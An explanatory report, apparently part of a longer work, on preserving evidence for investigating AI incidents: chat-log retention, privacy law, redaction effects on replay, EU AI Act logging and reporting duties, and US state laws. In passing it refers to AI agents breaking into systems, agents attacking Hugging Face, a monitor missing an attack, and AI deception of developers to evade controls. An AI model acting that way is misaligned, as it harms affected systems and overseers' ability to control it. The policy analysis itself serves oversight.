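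Some of these allegations need qualifying. The October agreement, which the publishers signed, refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the preservation order, yet the motion claims that OpenAI took no steps to comply. The publishers also complain that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. Compressed logs still exist, and an investigator who knows the account and date may be able to recover one.

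The deletions matter more for rare events. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October in which OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million. If the million deleted conversations had contained them at ten times that rate, the original sample would have had about 35 instead of 24. If people deleted chats for unrelated reasons, the replacements would have made almost no difference. Nobody can tell from the surviving logs which is true.

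As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether they could settle the main copyright questions without a trial.

A random sample can help estimate how often a model does something, but it rarely contains the conversation behind a particular incident. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, any given one would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a sample of 20 million.

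### Retention periods and late discoveries

The table gives terms the three companies published in 2025. Providers revise their terms often, so an investigator needs the version in force on the day of the conversation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years for data from users who allow training | 18 months by default in Gemini, adjustable by the user; up to 72 hours with activity saving off |
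| Business and API use | Enterprise administrators set the period; 30 days for API logs | 30 days by default for API logs | Workspace administrators set the period; 55 days for Gemini API logs |
| Zero retention | No logging of inputs or outputs on eligible services | No storage by default, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse | Available on the Vertex AI cloud service with the right settings |
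| Flagged or reviewed content | Longer if law or security requires it, with no fixed period | Up to two years, and seven for safety scores | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

For consumer chats, the 30 days usually start when the user presses "delete", so a conversation that nobody deletes can last for years. API logs expire automatically. Companies commonly run their agents through an API, so the logs of an agent that damages a live system may be among the first deleted. With zero retention, the only copy is in the customer's own recorder, and a customer who is at fault may be reluctant to share it.

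How much a schedule loses depends on how late incidents come to light. If the delay until discovery averages D days and follows an exponential distribution, the share of incidents discovered within a retention period of R days is

1 − e^(−R/D)

If incidents were discovered after an average of 90 days, keeping logs for 30 days would preserve them for only 28% of incidents, while keeping them for 180 days would preserve them for 86%. These figures assume a particular distribution of delays, but long delays do happen. Anthropic staff found the Opus 4.6 break-in about seven months after the run, and could study it only because the company had kept its evaluation transcripts for longer than a month.

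A provider also has to be able to find and interpret the logs it keeps. The News Plaintiffs quote Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's witness, as saying in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier effort to pull individual conversations from the company's main offline storage. They also quote a letter in which OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. An investigator who can't tell which field holds the model version or the system prompt may be unable to set up a replay, even with the complete record.

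### The case for deletion

A provider can't leak, misuse or hand over a conversation that it no longer has. In November 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that they shared things like files, passwords and payment details with it. Almost none of these conversations will ever help explain an incident, but storing them puts every user at risk from thieves and curious employees. People who know that a provider keeps the conversations they delete may also stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner.

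Legal protection for stored chats is limited. Stein considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phones the authorities had tapped, because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI and the company kept them in the normal course of business. Confidentiality orders restrict who can read the logs, but deletion is the only safeguard users can apply themselves. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger says that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data.

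European law starts from a similar principle. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its stated purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when that purpose has ended or they withdraw the consent the processing relied on.

The right to erasure has an exception for data that an organisation must keep to meet a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, but an order from a New York court doesn't qualify. Another exception covers data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It might apply to a US lawsuit, but only as far as keeping the data is necessary, which would be hard to show for every deleted chat in Europe. OpenAI obeyed the order while maintaining that it conflicted with its privacy standards, and European data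 was the first to be exempted.

The exception for legal claims helps an investigator once there is a dispute about a particular conversation, but it is a poor basis for keeping every conversation in case a dispute arises. For that, the provider would need another justification, such as investigating security incidents, and a retention period that fits it. EU rules on AI also set minimum retention periods for some logs. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a user who needs a conversation for a legal claim can ask the provider to keep it and stop using it for anything else.

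Deletion can also protect the company by removing evidence of its own failures, and a user's right to delete can conflict with the interests of someone he has harmed. The woman who sued OpenAI over a stalker, for instance, needed the logs from his account. Deletion within weeks still seems the better default for ordinary chats. The case for keeping logs longer is stronger for agents that can spend money or change live systems, since the people they harm may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

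### Why a redacted log gives a different replay

The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so companies could keep anonymous logs for longer, but free text is hard to anonymise. Someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may be recognisable without a name, and removing all three details could make the conversation useless.

Redaction also changes the experiment. For example, a user might write that his neighbour Tomasz Zielinski has been filming him since 3 March, and the stored version might read "[NAME] has been filming me since [DATE]". The placeholders are different tokens, and probably a different number of them. Activations at every later token depend on them, so a teacher-forced pass no longer recovers those from the original conversation. The model may also treat text full of brackets as a template or a test and respond less seriously.

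In effect, the redaction tool has made a counterfactual edit that nobody chose. Such edits can greatly change a model's response. In one version of Kimi K2.5's fundraising task, for example, changing the country was enough to prevent most of the warnings. A tool that replaces place names could do the same by accident. Replacing numbers could matter just as much if the incident involves a wrong payment or a dose of medicine.

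Realistic substitutes are better than placeholders, provided the tool uses the same substitute for a person throughout. If it gives two people the same label, the model can no longer tell them apart. An investigator can create several versions with different invented names and resample each. If the harmful answer appears at a similar rate in all of them, the name probably made little difference, although the original could still have had an effect, for example if it was a celebrity's.

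While the provider still has the original log, it can measure the effect of redaction by running a teacher-forced pass on both versions and recording how much the probabilities of the model's answer differ. Even if the average difference is small, redaction may have affected the decisive token. The provider can instead keep the removed values in a sealed table and restore them for an approved replay, but the table is then as sensitive as the original log.

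### Ways to keep less

A provider can keep the sessions that a safety classifier flags and delete the rest on schedule. Suppose a service has 100 million sessions a month, 1,000 of them seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 70% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would keep 700 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Almost all users would have none of their sessions kept, but the 300 missed sessions would be deleted, and they may be the most instructive, like the Mythos 5 attack that one of Anthropic's monitors missed. The investigator would also have few ordinary sessions for comparison.

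**Encrypted storage with shared keys.** The provider can encrypt every session and split the key among, say, five holders, so that any three can open a log together. The holders could include an outside body, and the rules could require a reported injury or a court order before they open a log. A thief or a single employee would get nothing readable, and the full record would survive for replay. If each user's logs have their own key, the provider can honour a deletion request by destroying that key. However, the GDPR still applies to encrypted data while someone can decrypt it, and a court could compel the keyholders to open far more logs than they had planned.

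OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it was developing client-side encryption, which would make stored messages unreadable even to the company. Automated systems would look for safety problems and could pass serious cases to human reviewers. An investigator would then depend on those alerts and on whatever the user chose to share.

Users could keep the logs themselves by downloading a complete, encrypted record of each session and deciding later whether to release it. This works well when the user is the victim, but badly when the user is the culprit or has lost the phone that held the record. An ordinary chat export isn't enough for a replay, because it can lack the system prompt, the hidden reasoning and the model version. The provider could include these in a form that only an authorised investigator could read.

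A user could alter his copy of a conversation, so the provider needs a way to check it. The provider can compute a cryptographic hash of each session, then delete the session and keep the hash. With a common method, each hash takes 32 bytes, so a billion sessions would need 32 gigabytes. If someone later presents a transcript with the same hash, it is almost certainly the text that the provider hashed. The hash can't restore a lost conversation and, like NovaFabric's signatures, can't prove that the record was accurate. The provider should deposit the hashes with an outsider when it computes them, so that it can't replace them later.

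If a whole session has only one hash, redacting a single name makes the log impossible to verify against it. Hashing each message or field separately lets an investigator verify the parts she receives while the rest stay hidden. The provider has to add a secret random value to each field before hashing it. Otherwise, someone with a modern graphics card could recover a hidden ten-digit phone number by hashing all ten billion possibilities within seconds and finding the match.

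For ordinary chats, user-held copies with deposited fingerprints would protect privacy best and still let a victim prove what a model had written. But investigators can't get those copies if the user refuses to cooperate, so for agents with access to other people's systems, the provider also needs to store encrypted logs.

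## What the law requires to be kept: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from some AI systems for at least six months, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the weights of the model that produced them. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of the Act's record-keeping duties until December 2027 or August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

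The postponed duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or emergency calls, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act places duties on the provider, which sells the system under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it professionally. Separate rules, which already apply, cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones.

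### Logs and documents

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help the provider and deployer identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article has no general requirement to record prompts, outputs or model versions.

The Act sets a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. A log could include all these fields without recording which weights or settings the system used.

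Article 12 also covers events that may amount to a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the underlying model could qualify, and the log should then help show when it happened. A provider that had planned for model updates might not have to record them.

Article 19 of the amended AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months is much longer than the 30 days that many API logs are kept, but it would have been too short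 for the Opus 4.6 break-in, which Anthropic found after about seven months.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act sets a longer retention period for documents. Providers must keep the technical documentation and quality-management records for ten years after the system goes on the market, so if an incident happens in the ninth year, the documents may be gone a year later. The technical documentation includes details such as software versions and the intended hardware. An investigator could learn from it how the provider designed the system, but not which server or model version handled a particular request.

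### Reporting an incident without spoiling the evidence

Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague.

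Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused or probably caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

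The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to protecting the evidence for a replay, but the provider doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission. The rule also applies only to investigations, so it may not cover a routine update that happens to replace the model.

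Article 20, by contrast, requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Rapid correction protects users, and a provider could preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the system first, but neither article requires this.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
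| Event logging and six-month retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Ten-year document retention (Article 18) | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to the same dates |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect |
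| Incident tracking and reports (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Retention on the order of the AI Office | Companies under its direct supervision | Available since August 2026 |

Article 73 probably has no effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market when those rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Replacing the model inside an old system could end its exemption if the replacement counts as a significant design change.

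### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). It doesn't specify what information is relevant. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, and its powers include requesting information and access to models. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

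The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the incident commitments. Signatories send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports include the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis.

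The root cause analysis has to describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs. Signatories must keep the information they gather for at least five years. For investigators, this is the most useful retention rule now in force, because it covers the prompt and the answer. However, it applies only to what the company gathers after it learns of the incident, which may be little if the company has already deleted the conversation. Investigators also still need the checkpoint, because they can't test a different explanation with a written analysis.

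The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show another gap, which is that the Act may not cover models that are still being tested before release. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model, which suggests that incidents during pre-release testing count. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, may therefore fall outside Article 55.

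### A model replaced after two weeks

Suppose a software company sells an app that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The app sends each call to a general-purpose model hosted by another company. A private ambulance service uses the app, and one night the model gives low priority to a woman having a heart attack. She survives with serious injuries. Two weeks later, the model company puts a new model behind the same API name and deletes the old weights.

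Even if all the postponed rules applied to this app, they would preserve little of what a replay needs:

| Item | Does a rule require keeping it? | For how long | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only if the app's event log includes it | At least six months | Software company and ambulance service, each for the logs it controls |
| System prompt | Not by name, though the log or technical documentation may include it | Six months for logs, ten years from launch for documentation | Software company; also the ambulance service for logs it controls |
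| Seed | Only if the event log includes it | At least six months | Whichever of the two controls the log |
| Tool results | Only if the event log includes them | At least six months | Whichever of the two controls the log |
| Weights | No | No period | Nobody |
| Serving stack | Only as a general description in the technical documentation | Ten years from launch | Software company |

The model company knows the seed, the batch sizes and the exact weights, but it isn't the provider or deployer of the high-risk system, so the six-month rule doesn't cover its logs. If the model has systemic risk and the company has signed the Code, it must keep what it gathers about the incident for five years. That would probably include the prompt and output, but the Code doesn't require the company to keep the weights.

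The reporting deadlines don't help much either. If the software company learns of the injury on the day it happens, it has up to 15 days to report it, but the model company deletes the weights on day 14. The authority could therefore first hear of the incident when a replay is no longer possible. If the woman had died, the report would be due by day 10, leaving four days to save the model, but Article 73 gives the authority seven days after the notification to take appropriate measures.

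A contract could fill some of the gap. Article 25 requires the software company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act. They could agree that the supplier will attach a version identifier to every answer, announce model changes, and keep the old weights after an incident. A small software company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large supplier. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which could help.

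If one company had made both the model and the app, the AI Office would supervise the app directly and receive the incident report. Under Article 75a, the Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. "Data" could reasonably include weights, but the article doesn't mention them, and the order would have to arrive before the company deleted them.

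If the injury happened in December 2026, the rules would require even less to be kept. The software company and ambulance service would have no duty under the Act to keep logs, and probably none to report. Only the model company might have to act, and only if its model had systemic risk.

### California and New York

The two main US state laws on frontier models focus on much larger disasters. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators amended to follow California's more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

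| | EU Article 55 and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious incidents, including a single death or serious injury | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Largely the same as California |
| Deadline | Two to 15 days under the Code | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
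| Must the developer preserve evidence? | Code signatories keep incident information for five years | No duty to keep transcripts or weights | No duty to keep transcripts or weights |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The woman's injury would probably not qualify, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so it could probably count only as deception. That would require the agents to have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increased a catastrophic risk.

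A report under SB 53 can be very short, giving only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state would need much more information to find out why the incident happened. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, but this requirement covered only tests, not records of real incidents.

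### Proposals for mandatory investigations

The Hugging Face attack led METR to call for independent root-cause investigations. One followed, and a critic of it wanted the law to guarantee investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The main argument for requiring this access by law is that OpenAI could set the limits of that investigation itself.

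As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the two states appears to require an independent investigation after an incident. The nearest equivalent is in the amended AI Act, which lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and order access to the systems it supervises. The office doesn't have to use these powers, and their purpose is to check compliance with the Act. An investigator might find that a company had followed every rule and still need access to the model to find out what caused the harm.

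In the US, an aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders from the moment of an accident until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them, so preserving the evidence doesn't depend on how quickly an official responds. None of the three laws gives investigators of AI incidents this advantage.

Mandatory investigations could make companies and their staff less open, because anything they disclose might be used against them in court. US law reduces this risk in aviation by barring the NTSB's reports as evidence in damages suits. The EU has taken a smaller step. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

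Security is a stronger objection. Letting an investigator run a model with advanced hacking skills creates another possible way for thieves to steal it. Also, few people outside the developers have the skills to do the work. Both problems are easier to manage if the investigators work on the developer's premises, but the investigators then depend on the developer's staff and equipment.

### The case against a full replay record

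The Act's logging rules were written to help trace and monitor AI systems, and there are good reasons not to require every company to keep everything a replay needs. The cost of storage is the weakest reason. A million calls a month, at 5,000 tokens per call and 4 bytes per token, take up 20 gigabytes. Storing six months of these calls at $23 per terabyte a month would cost less than $3 a month. Building a reliable recorder, protecting it and answering requests for the data would cost more. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because compliance was a greater burden than it had expected, and small companies would find extra duties hardest to meet.

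Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who sees the record than to delete it. A system prompt or serving configuration may be valuable to competitors, but Article 21 requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. A supplier could also keep the weights itself and run approved replays for the authority, without giving the software company a copy.

Data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary, is the strongest argument against keeping transcripts for a long time. Emergency calls contain addresses, medical details and callers' voices. The argument is much weaker against keeping weights and serving configurations. Models can memorise some personal data from training, but keeping another copy of a checkpoint adds far less personal data than keeping millions of calls.

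Lawmakers could therefore treat these items differently. They could require a company that learns of a possible serious incident to save the transcript, checkpoint and serving configuration immediately, and to keep them until the authority releases them. To cover incidents discovered late, they could also require companies to keep every retired checkpoint for a fixed period, such as two years. In the ambulance case, such a rule would have saved the weights if it had also covered the model company.
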